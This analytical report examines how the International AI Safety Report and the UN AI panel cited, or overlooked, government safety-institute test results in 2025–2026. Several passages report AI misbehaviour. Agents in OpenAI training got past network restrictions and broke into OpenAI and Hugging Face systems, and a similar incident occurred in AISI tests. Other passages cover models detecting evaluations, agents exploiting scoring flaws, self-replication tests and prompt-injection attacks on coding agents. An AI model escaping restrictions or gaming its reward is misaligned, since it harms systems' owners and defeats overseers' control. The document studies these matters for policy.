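| Biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 (22%) | 0 |
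| Loss of control | 81 | 14 (17%) | 1 |
| Summary table of technical safeguards | 57 | 12 (21%) | 0 |

The institute figures are minimums, because a paper by three academics and one AISI researcher looks like any other paper. The industry figures are probably a little low too, because a paper with exactly half its authors at a company gets no asterisk. The counts also don't measure how much the reports rely on each work, so a system card that supports five important claims counts the same as a paper that supports half a sentence.

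The first 300 entries in the list, which mostly support the chapter on capabilities, show a similar pattern. Companies published 93 of them (31%), including nine system cards or model cards. Many others come from independent evaluators and research groups, including at least six from METR and about 20 from Epoch AI. Only one entry is an institute's own publication, AISI's 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations, which describes a policy and contains no test results. The report cites it for the point that nobody can design tests for every way a model might fail.

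The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025, when there was very little government testing to cite. AISI had published its results on five anonymous models, the network had run its pilot, and the two joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were only weeks old. More test results were available by the second edition. That edition also had a narrower scope, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This scope was much closer to what the institutes test, so one might have expected their results to take up more room.

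### Biology

The biology section relies heavily on tests that companies ran on their own models. Its main chart compares leading models with experts on benchmarks that resemble parts of weapons development. The best models come close to the experts or beat them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published all the scores.

The best evidence that a model could help a novice also comes from a company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an experiment in which models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did on proxy tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give reasons to discount those studies, such as small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and conclude that larger studies are needed.

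OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own products, but these results are more believable because they went against the companies' commercial interests. The published results may still be selective, since each company decides which experiments to run and which to describe.

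At least one important result came from a study without an industry asterisk, which found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. So the claim that models have expert-level knowledge doesn't depend entirely on the companies' evidence, though the claim that this knowledge helps novices depends on it almost entirely.

AISI had evidence on both points. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD holders and describes studies of novices, but it appeared in December 2025, too late for the 2026 edition. AISI had also tested the biology skills of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 but withheld the findings. This material probably wouldn't have changed the 2026 edition's conclusions, since AISI's published results agree with them. It would have given them stronger support, because AISI doesn't sell the models it tests.

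The writers note that some developers and researchers give much more detail than others about tests on biological and chemical weapons, and that some results are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns". Data on how states use AI is often classified. Researchers may also accidentally break national security laws or weapons treaties by running a realistic experiment or by publishing it, so many use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. A government institute can get around the first of these legal problems more easily than a university can, but it still faces the second.

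### Hacking

Companies provide more of the evidence on cyberattacks than on the other two risks, mainly because they can see the attacks. A developer can watch criminals using its model, and a security company can study the malware on its customers' computers. In the Report's table of trends in real attacks, 11 of the 14 sources are marked with the asterisk for industry sources. An institute's test measures what a model can do, so it couldn't replace this evidence of how criminals are using models.

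The institutes could have contributed more to the evidence on capabilities. The Report's chart of hacking skills shows the best scores over time on four benchmarks, including Cybench. The US institute ran Cybench on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and CAISI ran it again in 2025, but the chart uses data from the researchers who built the benchmarks. This was a sensible choice for a chart because scores from different set-ups often don't match, as the network's pilot showed, though it meant that the institutes' scores added nothing to the argument.

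One much-quoted figure in the section does come from a government body, though not from an institute. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems looked for flaws in real software. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. (In the summary at the head of the section, they add that this put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The main text doesn't mention that ranking, so anyone who wants to repeat it should check it first.)

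The International AI Safety Report treats such scores with caution because most evaluations test single skills, not a whole attack. It cites an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. It also notes that outsiders who built better tools around some models got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. It concludes that AI systems cannot yet carry out cyberattacks on their own, because they lose track of what they are doing and fail to recover from simple errors.

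The report based that conclusion on models' inability to get through a long sequence of steps reliably. About two months after publication, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed its simulated attack on an undefended corporate network in three of ten attempts. The model was still not reliable, but the result weakens the report's reasoning because it shows that a model can sometimes complete the whole sequence.

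### Loss of control and persuasion

The only work credited to an institute in the three risk sections is an AISI chart on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The chart shows how Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o performed on tasks that self-replication would require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use it to support their statement that models cannot reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks of a company that rents out computing power. They cite a separate reference for the statement itself, probably AISI's research paper on the same tests.

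The chart and the sentence seem slightly inconsistent. The caption reports high scores on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but the sentence uses failing to get access to it as its example of what models can't do. These could both be true if models can easily rent a server but have trouble proving their identity. Confirming this would require AISI's breakdown of the tasks.

Without AISI's work, the statement about self-replication would lose its main measurement, but the broader conclusion that current systems cannot bring about a loss of control would still be supported by research showing that agents fail at long tasks. The report cites METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this reassurance was expected to weaken with time.

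They also describe models that detect when someone is testing them. The evidence for this comes from developers' tests before release and from outside evaluators. It includes passages where o3's reasoning raised the possibility that its task was a test.

The section on manipulation relies much more on an institute paper. AISI's study of political persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest experiment in the Report's table of such studies, with almost 77,000 participants. The Report's only estimate of how persuasion grows with scale comes from this AISI-funded experiment: a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training makes a model about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive.

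### Safeguards and reliability

The Report's treatment of safeguards depends on another institute paper, though readers may not realise it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, examines what happens when developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, is one of its ten authors. The Report cites the paper at least seven times, in the sections on cyberattacks, biology, access to information and technical safeguards. It uses the paper to support the claim that filtering can stop a model from learning about biological threats, and that this makes an open-weight model harder to tamper with.

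The paper is government-supported science, but not a government test of a frontier model. The researchers trained models themselves and studied the effects. The claim about filtering would be noticeably weaker without this paper, although the report also cites other work on the subject.

The report also mentions institutes as builders of tools. It says that evaluations of AI agents are scarce and lack standards, and lists some efforts to address this, including NIST's evaluations of agent hijacking and an AISI toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. It doesn't include what either institute found when it used these tools.

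### Results the writers could have used

Several institute results were public in time for the 2026 edition but do not appear in its sections on cyberattacks, biology, reliability or loss of control. One is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which compared how easily attackers could hijack agents built on different models. The reliability section has a box on this kind of attack, and the comparison would have given readers an idea of how much models differ in their vulnerability to it.

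The network's joint exercise of July 2025 would also have been relevant to the 2026 report. In it, the network's members were trying to agree on how to test agents, which is the gap the report identifies. The full account of the exercise came out only in 2026, so there may have been too little to cite when the report was written.

The joint reports of 2024 had become less useful by 2026. They covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both more than a year old by then, and the scores would have been little help in judging the best models of the day. The reports' lessons about method last longer. For example, o1's biology scores fell when the US institute removed the multiple-choice answers. The International AI Safety Report makes the same point about multiple-choice tests but cites other research for it.

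These omissions have two plausible explanations. The writers may have had few government results that were recent, detailed and on the right subject, or they may prefer research papers, which would be natural for a team of mostly academics. The DeepSeek evaluation is some evidence for the second explanation, because it was recent, detailed and public. But it is only one case, and the writers had a reason to be wary of it, since the US commerce secretary had used it to advertise American AI.

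In biology, the first explanation is clearly better. There was no recent institute report with biology scores for the writers to overlook.

### The cut-off and the delay

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February 2026 and draws on evidence "published before December 2025", in the words of Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The final two months went on review, editing and production. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, then the largest published collection of government test results, came out a few weeks after the cut-off, so it could not be used as evidence.

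The Report seems to have included the persuasion study because an earlier version existed. *Science* published the study on 4 December, a few days after the cut-off, so the writers must have either used a draft that was already public or made an exception. An institute that posts a preprint can get its findings into the Report months before a journal publishes them.

The paper on filtering training data appeared in August 2025, and the Report cited it six months later. The delay for AISI's self-replication tests can only be estimated. They included Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the results had to be public by the end of November, so the Report cited them between about two months and a year after the tests. When the Report came out, GPT-4o, the other model in the chart, had been available for 21 months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger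 models.

Information from companies can reach the Report faster. In November 2025, the last month before the cut-off, a developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a real intrusion. The Report included this less than three months later.

A yearly report can't avoid delays like these. Suppose that institutes publish their results evenly through the year. The average result then waits six months for the cut-off and another two for publication, so it is eight months old on the day the Report comes out. The unluckiest result, published just after the previous cut-off, is 14 months old. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, eight months is enough for the length to grow by a factor of

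2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3.

A measurement of that trend would therefore be off by a factor of about three before anyone could read it. That figure excludes the time between the test and the institute's own publication, which was at least four weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Bengio's team introduced Key Updates to deal with this problem. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), published in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

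Both Key Updates came out late in 2025, within four months of the next full edition, so they were little help to anyone who needed an up-to-date assessment that summer. According to its disclaimer, the second is a synthesis of existing research, like the full editions. A Key Update can shorten the wait between publication and citation, but it can't help when an institute hasn't published a result.

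By December 2026 the evidence in the latest full edition was a year old. It predates AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the July incident in which AISI's agents acted against real targets, and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If the next edition follows the same timetable, it will appear around February 2027 and can use all of these. It will also help show why the 2026 edition contains so little government testing. A lack of published tests in 2025, at least on the leading closed models, could reasonably explain that gap. The same explanation won't hold for hacking in the next edition, though it still will for biology.

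### What the writers say about access

The 2026 edition lists unequal access to information as one of the four main obstacles to managing AI risks. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the companies that build AI systems know important things about them that outsiders don't, such as what went into the training data, which safety problems came up along the way and how a model did on internal tests. The companies keep much of this private.

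The writers accept that some of the secrecy is justified, for example to protect intellectual property and keep models secure. They add that it can also hide bad practice, including the use of copyrighted data without permission. They use research on training data to link the secrecy to safety. If removing certain material keeps a model from learning about biological threats, an auditor who doesn't know what the data contained can't tell whether the developer removed it.

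High training costs make the inequality worse. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Hardly anyone outside the companies can afford to repeat a training run, whereas sceptics in most sciences can repeat an experiment. The companies also have internal models that are more capable than those they sell, so outsiders may be studying outdated models.

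According to the report, policymakers also have limited information about how developers test their models and how well safeguards work. No standard external audit exists to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. But the EU, California and China have begun to require or encourage more disclosure, and better open-weight models give researchers capable systems to study. It was too early to tell whether the new rules were helping, according to the report.

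This account is convincing but incomplete. It mostly treats governments as outsiders, although some are partly insiders because their institutes test models before release. The UK and Rwanda both nominated advisers to the Report, but a minister in London can ask AISI about a model that is still weeks from release, while a minister in Kigali will usually have to wait for the developer's system card. The Report discusses the gap between companies and everyone else at length but barely covers this gap between governments.

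The omission also affects one of the Report's central ideas, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before there is good evidence may choose harmful or useless measures, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. The Report presents this mainly as a problem of slow science, but for some risks, part of the evidence may already exist in an institute's files. A government without access to those files faces a harder dilemma than one with access, and sharing them could help, as could more research.

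### Whether the writers saw unpublished results

The reports show no sign of using unpublished test results. Their sections on cyberattacks, biology and loss of control attribute nothing to confidential information or private communication, and they give numbered references for test findings. But many people with access to unpublished results were close to the drafting, so there are several ways such a result could have reached the text.

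The secretariat is the most obvious link between AISI and the report. The 2026 edition lists 14 members, nine from AISI and five from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. According to the official press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire), AISI hosts the secretariat to provide operational support, which doesn't require access to test results.

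Government nominees on the advisory panel had less opportunity to influence the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the panel as giving "technical feedback only", and a summary on Bengio's website adds that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Some nominees come from countries with their own institutes and may have known about unpublished tests, which could have informed their comments on a draft.

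The text also had 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know what the institutes found in their models. A company could correct a mistake in the draft by pointing to a published document, but it would have little reason to volunteer a bad result that nobody else knew about.

Some of the researchers behind institute papers were also involved in the Report. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author of AISI's persuasion study, was an informal reviewer. Stephen Casper, second author of the paper on filtering training data, belonged to the Report's writing group. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and both papers were public. It may help explain why these papers feature more prominently than CAISI's reports, since people tend to cite work they know well.

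The chart on self-replication is the best evidence that AISI kept its unpublished results from the writers. It uses older, published results from two ageing models. While the writers were finishing the Report, AISI was preparing its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results up to the summer of 2025. Success on simplified steps towards self-replication had by then passed 60%. If the writers had seen those figures, they would have had little reason to use the older ones.

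Tests could still have influenced the Report without being cited. A reviewer who knew of an alarming test could have suggested replacing "unlikely" with "uncertain" without giving the reason, and no reader could detect it. Such a change might make the Report more accurate, but the judgement would then rest on evidence that other scientists couldn't examine. Publishing reviewers' comments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for its reports, would make it easier to check for such influence.

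### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The second edition's advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries (IISD lists 28, leaving out the UK), but none from the United States.

Backing the Report commits a government to very little. The panel's members do not endorse any policy, and according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The US government seems to have had little to risk by staying. Its refusal looks like a statement about international cooperation on AI, and fits with the delegation's rejection of "global governance" at the summit in India later that month.

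Americans contributed to the report despite the decision. Nine of the writers give a US university as their affiliation, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The writers also cite US government research, including NIST's work and the DARPA contest, which they can do without permission because the documents are public.

The Report lost an official American reader. A nominee familiar with CAISI's work could have told the writers about evaluations they had missed, such as the one of DeepSeek, and warned them if a claim about American models was out of date. For the next edition, the pause in CAISI's public reports in 2026 is likely to be the more serious loss, because a nominee can point the writers only to results they are allowed to cite.

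## What the UN panel cited in 2026

Like the Report, the UN panel made little use of government tests. Its first publication, the Preliminary Report of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), lists 386 references. None is an institute report, though at least three are institute papers. The panel took more from the Report itself, which Yoshua Bengio also chairs, and from AI companies. In September it published a brief on a security incident at OpenAI, naming the companies and a nonprofit as its main sources.

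### The 386 references

| Kind of source | Entries | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Institute reports | 0 | None |
| Institute papers | 4 (three papers) | Persuasion, testing methods, models' written reasoning |
| System cards, which may contain developer-reported results | 0 | None |
| The Report and a Key Update | 3 (two works) | The "evidence dilemma", developers' control of information, misuse |
| Documents issued by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 9 | Safety policies, hacking, use of AI |
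| Works by Epoch AI and METR | At least 9 | Trends in capabilities and investment |

The three institute papers all come from AISI. They are a study of political persuasion (which the panel lists twice), a study of simulated cyberattacks, and a paper on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The monitoring paper is easy to miss as AISI work because most of its authors work elsewhere, many of them at AI companies. But its first author, Tomek Korbak, and several others worked at AISI when it came out.

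Three is a minimum, because the panel shortens long author lists and gives no affiliations. The panel does not attribute any finding to AISI or CAISI in the text, so a minister reading the Preliminary Report would not learn that government scientists helped produce any of its evidence.

The share of institute papers is small partly because the panel covers seven domains, including education, farming, children's rights and the economy, and the institutes have little to say about most of them. In the section on measuring AI, two of the 17 works cited are institute papers, a respectable share, but the panel cites both for points about method and gives no test result from either.

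The panel took its measurements of what models can do mainly from independent research groups. Its chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, and another chart combines Epoch AI's capabilities index with METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. These are sensible sources for charts because both groups publish long data series that readers can look up by model, which AISI's pooled trends don't allow.

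The panel doesn't seem to have avoided government sources on principle, since it cites the US cybersecurity agency, the US Food and Drug Administration, a committee of the House of Lords and the European Commission. The Commission belongs to the network of institutes, but the documents cited are guidance on reporting incidents and a plan for age checks, not tests. Nothing in the Preliminary Report indicates that the panel hesitated to rely on one country's security institute for a judgement about another country's models, though a body with members from China, Russia and the United States might.

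Haste is a better explanation. The members first met in March 2026 and finished in about three months, with one three-day plenary meeting and more than 60 virtual meetings. The reference list has errors that suggest rushed work. At least 40 entries repeat a work listed elsewhere, so there are fewer than 350 different works. Two articles on African languages in healthcare, with different titles and authors, have the same web address. For the claim that synthetic media make it harder to tell what is authentic, the panel cites a paper on how much AI models memorise computer code.

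People who write quickly also tend to cite work they already know. At least nine of the panel's 40 members are authors of works on its list. Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is an author of both the paper on written reasoning and the Report. All members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of an institute. The list would probably be different if one of them had spent the previous year running tests at AISI or CAISI.

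### The persuasion study

AISI's study of persuasion influences the Preliminary Report more than any other institute work. The panel cites it four times, under two different reference numbers, including for the claims that post-training (adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training) can make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that prompting can add "a further 27%". The panel also uses it to argue that small open models can be trained to persuade as well as frontier models, which would make the technique available to almost anyone.

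Both percentages are relative increases, not the share of the audience a model wins over. If an ordinary model moves people's opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a model that is 51% more persuasive would move them by about 12 points. That could matter in a close election, but it falls far short of controlling what people think.

The words "a further" also imply that one gain comes on top of the other, which isn't in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the two figures separately, as the largest gain from each method. If the gains did compound, a developer who used both methods would get a model about 92% more persuasive (1.51 × 1.27 ≈ 1.92). The two figures alone can't establish that, because prompting and post-training may work partly in the same way, such as by getting the model to pack more facts and claims into its answers.

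The panel got the study's main lesson right, that developers' choices largely determine how persuasive a model is. But it gave less weight to the finding that post-training and prompting mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual. It introduced the subject by warning of "personalized, real-time and adaptive persuasion", which puts personalisation first. A government that followed this emphasis might concentrate on stopping companies from using personal data to target voters, and pay too little attention to how companies train their models.

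The 2026 edition of the Report used the same study for a different figure, the gain in persuasiveness from more computing power in training. The two bodies don't contradict each other, but both took their main figures on AI persuasion from one set of experiments, so the same concern appearing in both documents isn't two independent pieces of evidence.

AISI may have influenced the panel slightly more than the citations show. The panel writes that between 15% and 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation. It cites two works for this. One is a two-page article in the same issue of *Science* as AISI's study, and is probably a commentary on that study. If so, some of the evidence came from AISI.

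### The study of simulated attacks

AISI's other test-based paper measured how far seven models could get through two simulated cyberattacks. The panel cites it once, together with a paper from OpenAI on economically valuable tasks, to support the remark that evaluators are moving from fixed questions to tests in which a model has to act. The panel doesn't mention how any of the models did.

The remark is correct, and the paper is a good example of it. But the panel's two-page box on the hacking abilities of frontier models doesn't cite the paper, although someone on the panel evidently knew of the study by the time the text was finished. Perhaps different members wrote about measurement and security, which would be unsurprising with 40 authors and three months to write.

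The panel adds that tests of this kind are expensive to build and that few organisations have invested enough to create them. It does not mention that one of the few, AISI, is a public body, which would have helped readers who wanted to know whether governments can do this work. The panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks as "embryonic". That is fair for most of the world, but hardly for AISI and CAISI, which had completed dozens of evaluations.

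The panel mentions the institutes as organisations only twice. It suggests that building national and regional institutes could help countries that lack expertise, and it includes the institutes' network, under its old name, in a list of forums where governments and developers already talk. In both cases it treats the institutes as part of governance rather than as a source of evidence.

### What the panel took from the Report

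The panel cites the 2026 edition of the Report seven times and a Key Update once. If the Report had contained many institute results, they could have reached the UN indirectly through these citations. For example, an AISI test could have appeared in the Report in February and in the panel's text in July, even if no panel member had read AISI's own publication.

Very few government test results reached the UN panel through the Report. The panel relies on the Report for the causes of recent progress in AI, the results of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a definition of alignment problems, the weakness of existing rules, and the misuse of open models. None of these points depends on an institute's test. The Report's main risk sections credit only one result to an institute, AISI's chart on self-replication, and the panel did not use it.

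The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted some ideas from the International AI Safety Report. The most important is the evidence dilemma, which the panel uses in its executive summary and as the main message of its section on governance. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the dilemma is a crucial challenge for decision-makers around the world.

The other idea, which the panel states in section 2.1, is that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel adds that without independent assessment, confidence in safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cites only the Report for this passage and gives no page number, so checking it means searching a very long document.

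For most governments, the statement is true or even overstates their access, since many receive only what the public can read. It's less accurate for the UK and the United States. AISI and CAISI run their own tests, which produce data the developer did not have, such as the time AISI's experts needed to get past a model's safeguards. In those cases, the developer controls access to the model and has whatever say over publication the secret agreements give it.

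If two governments already hold test results that the other 191 UN member states have never seen, the UN could seek more disclosure from those governments as well as from developers. The Report mostly treated governments as outsiders that receive only what developers choose to share, and the panel repeated this weakness by relying on the Report.

The UN panel's use of the Report is less surprising because the two share people. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German member of the panel, is listed as a contributor to the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues. AISI hosts the Report's secretariat, so AISI employees helped organise the series of publications that the panel cites for the claim that governments depend on developers.

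Claims are also harder to trace when one synthesis cites another. For example, the panel writes that several AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the mathematical Olympiad, and cites the Report. The Report also summarizes the result and cites another source, which the reader has to check to learn who ran the systems and who marked the answers. This is harmless for a famous result, but with a disputed claim about risk, each additional summary could leave out a qualification.

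The panel writes that "recent evaluation standards" highlight risks to physical security, including help with biological threats, and cites the First Key Update of October 2025. But the Key Update reviews research and doesn't set evaluation standards, so a reader could easily think that an official testing body had reached this conclusion.

### The box on hacking

The panel's longest discussion of a single model is a box on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It describes how advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated tools had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw. A model also turned publicly known flaws in Linux into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

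The box has three references: Anthropic's announcement of the programme through which it shared the model with selected organisations, a post by Mozilla about its Firefox browser, and the Key Update. The examples from OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux have no reference, but they match what Anthropic published. The model's score of 83.1% on CyberGym, against 66.6% for the previous generation, also matches what Anthropic published. In CyberGym, an agent has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws.

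The most striking figures come from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, which understates the increase, since 423 is between 14 and 21 times the earlier rate. But the number of bugs fixed depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are, and some of the increase must be due to the special effort Mozilla was making that month.

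These claims are easier to check than most of what companies publish about their own models. OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Linux and Firefox are open-source projects, so outside programmers can examine the flaws and the repairs. Mozilla did not build the model and has its own reputation to protect. Outsiders could not check how often the model raised false alarms, how much human help it had, or whether it would repeat its CyberGym score, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

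AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April, early enough for the panel to cite it. The panel cites Mozilla's post from May, and the latest date in its reference list is 1 June. AISI had also published a study of seven earlier models in March, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which included hacking, on 1 May.

AISI's results would have added evidence that the company sources lack, because its simulations tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack, not only whether it could find flaws. The simulations covered an undefended corporate network and industrial equipment. The panel's box warns about threats to critical infrastructure, and for an official responsible for a power station, the industrial simulation is more relevant than a bug in a video program. That official also needs to know about the lack of defenders. With AISI's results, the box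 would have been somewhat more alarming about complete attacks and more cautious in its claims about well-defended targets.

The omission also affects what the panel says about oversight. The panel writes that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, "without standardized evaluation or external verification", and cites Anthropic's two publications on Mythos Preview. That statement is defensible, because AISI had not verified Anthropic's thresholds. But AISI, a government institute, had independently tested Mythos Preview and published the scores, and the panel should have told its readers.

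### Other results the panel could have used

The panel pays much more attention than the Report to languages other than English, and warns that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. The network's second and third joint exercises dealt with this subject. Their publications were probably the institute publications most relevant to a UN body, but the panel cites none of them. The fuller report on the second exercise had been public since June 2025. The Farsi results from the third, in which less competent agents could look safer, would have usefully qualified the panel's warning.

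The panel twice cites a paper on attacks against AI agents, in which hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. That figure is the worst case for a few products. CAISI's 2025 comparison of agents built on DeepSeek and American models instead shows that the choice of model makes a big difference, which a government could act on when buying AI agents.

The panel lists biological and chemical misuse among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that "studies show" AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but doesn't say which ones. It could have cited AISI's experiment in which novices wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The panel would still have been right to remain uncertain, because someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

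Institute results would also have complicated the panel's central warning that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, which supports the warning. But when it compared two unnamed systems' safeguards against biological misuse, its experts took far longer to break the later system's, which counts against it. Pooled results can't show whether safeguards in general are improving quickly enough.

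### The sources of the September brief

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, a shorter document on a single issue, titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief uses a recent incident to explain how humans might lose control of more capable agents. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

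The panel describes its evidence as disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It doesn't name a government institute as a source for the incident, though "wider research" could well include institute papers. The two companies at least had different interests, since OpenAI had built the agents and had reason to play down its mistakes, while Hugging Face was the victim. METR gave the panel a third account, but it presumably depended on OpenAI for most of what it learned about what happened inside OpenAI's systems.

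AISI, a government body, had published similar evidence nearly seven weeks before the brief, in its report on the July incident in its own hacking tests. That incident involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and a different testing organisation, so it is good evidence on whether the problem was peculiar to OpenAI. However, the panel doesn't name AISI as a source in its summary.

The panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Its brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but makes no recommendations and doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. The brief is an "advance unedited version", and the panel plans to post updated versions at the same address, so a citation should give the version's date, as with a system card.

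The press release is more dramatic than the summary. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right, because the agents reached real systems but started out in OpenAI's training and evaluations, which are about the closest thing the AI industry has to a laboratory. The press release also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", but one incident is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

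### The criticism of the brief

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of case, framing, proposed solutions and "structural opacity". They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They think the panel presented a failure of security and oversight as a mystery about the model, and so shifted the blame away from the company.

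The critics also object to the panel's language. The brief contains a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. But they point out that elsewhere the panel compares the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". They argue that a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and the situation, and that nobody should read intentions into it.

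The agents' actions, such as getting past network restrictions, are on record, whatever one believes about their minds. Their reasons are much harder to establish, and explanations of them rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The critics are right to ask for caution, but they would be wrong to call this reasoning uninformative, because it can help predict what a model will do next even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model works. The AISI paper that the panel cited in July called monitoring this reasoning a fragile opportunity.

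An experiment can test explanations better than reading the agents' notes can. AISI ran such an experiment by replaying its own incident, but the results came out on 23 October, too late for the brief or its critics to use. An institute can run this kind of test without having the developer's stake in the result.

Tucker and colleagues see a pattern across the leading companies, in which testing failures are reported as startling behaviour by a machine and the publicity makes the products look powerful. Commercial hype can't be the whole explanation, because something similar happened in tests by AISI, a government institute with no product to promote. But AISI's permissive test conditions fit the critics' other point, that careless testing deserves much of the blame.

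The panel and its critics disagree less about causes than the titles suggest. The panel explains in the brief that training can lead agents to exploit flaws in how they are scored, and the critics say much the same. They disagree more about what to do. Tucker and colleagues want to hold companies liable under existing law, and think this would avoid relying on contested claims about catastrophe. The panel discusses liability but lists its difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm.

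The panel had conceded part of the criticism in advance. In the press release of 21 September, it called the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, but described the agents' behaviour as the graver concern. The dispute is therefore about which of the two to emphasise.

The complaint about opacity has some basis in the Preliminary Report. The panel names its members, its secretariat and its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund). But it doesn't say who drafted which section or name any outside reviewers, whereas the Report lists both its writers and its reviewers. The members affirm only "broad" agreement with the findings, and readers can't tell who disagreed or about what. For the box on hacking, for example, nobody outside the panel can find out whether the members rejected a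 suggestion to use AISI's results or nobody suggested it.

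## What the UN panel can ask for and see

The UN panel may ask anyone for test results, but nobody is required to provide them. The General Assembly gave it no power to demand documents, question officials or test models, so its access depends on the goodwill of governments, institutes and companies. The United States, which has the most leverage over the leading developers, voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel also has few rules for handling confidential information it receives.

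### Resolution 79/325

The panel's powers come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually called Resolution 79/325. About half of its four pages cover the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum that receives the panel's reports. The panel's task is to write scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It has no mandate to run tests, and it has no budget for them because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to find support for the panel "within existing resources".

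A test that AISI ran in March but did not publish is still "existing" research in the ordinary sense, and nothing in the resolution forbids the panel from using it. But the Assembly also told the panel to follow principles of scientific credibility and rigour, and it's hard to see how a score that nobody can look up would meet them.

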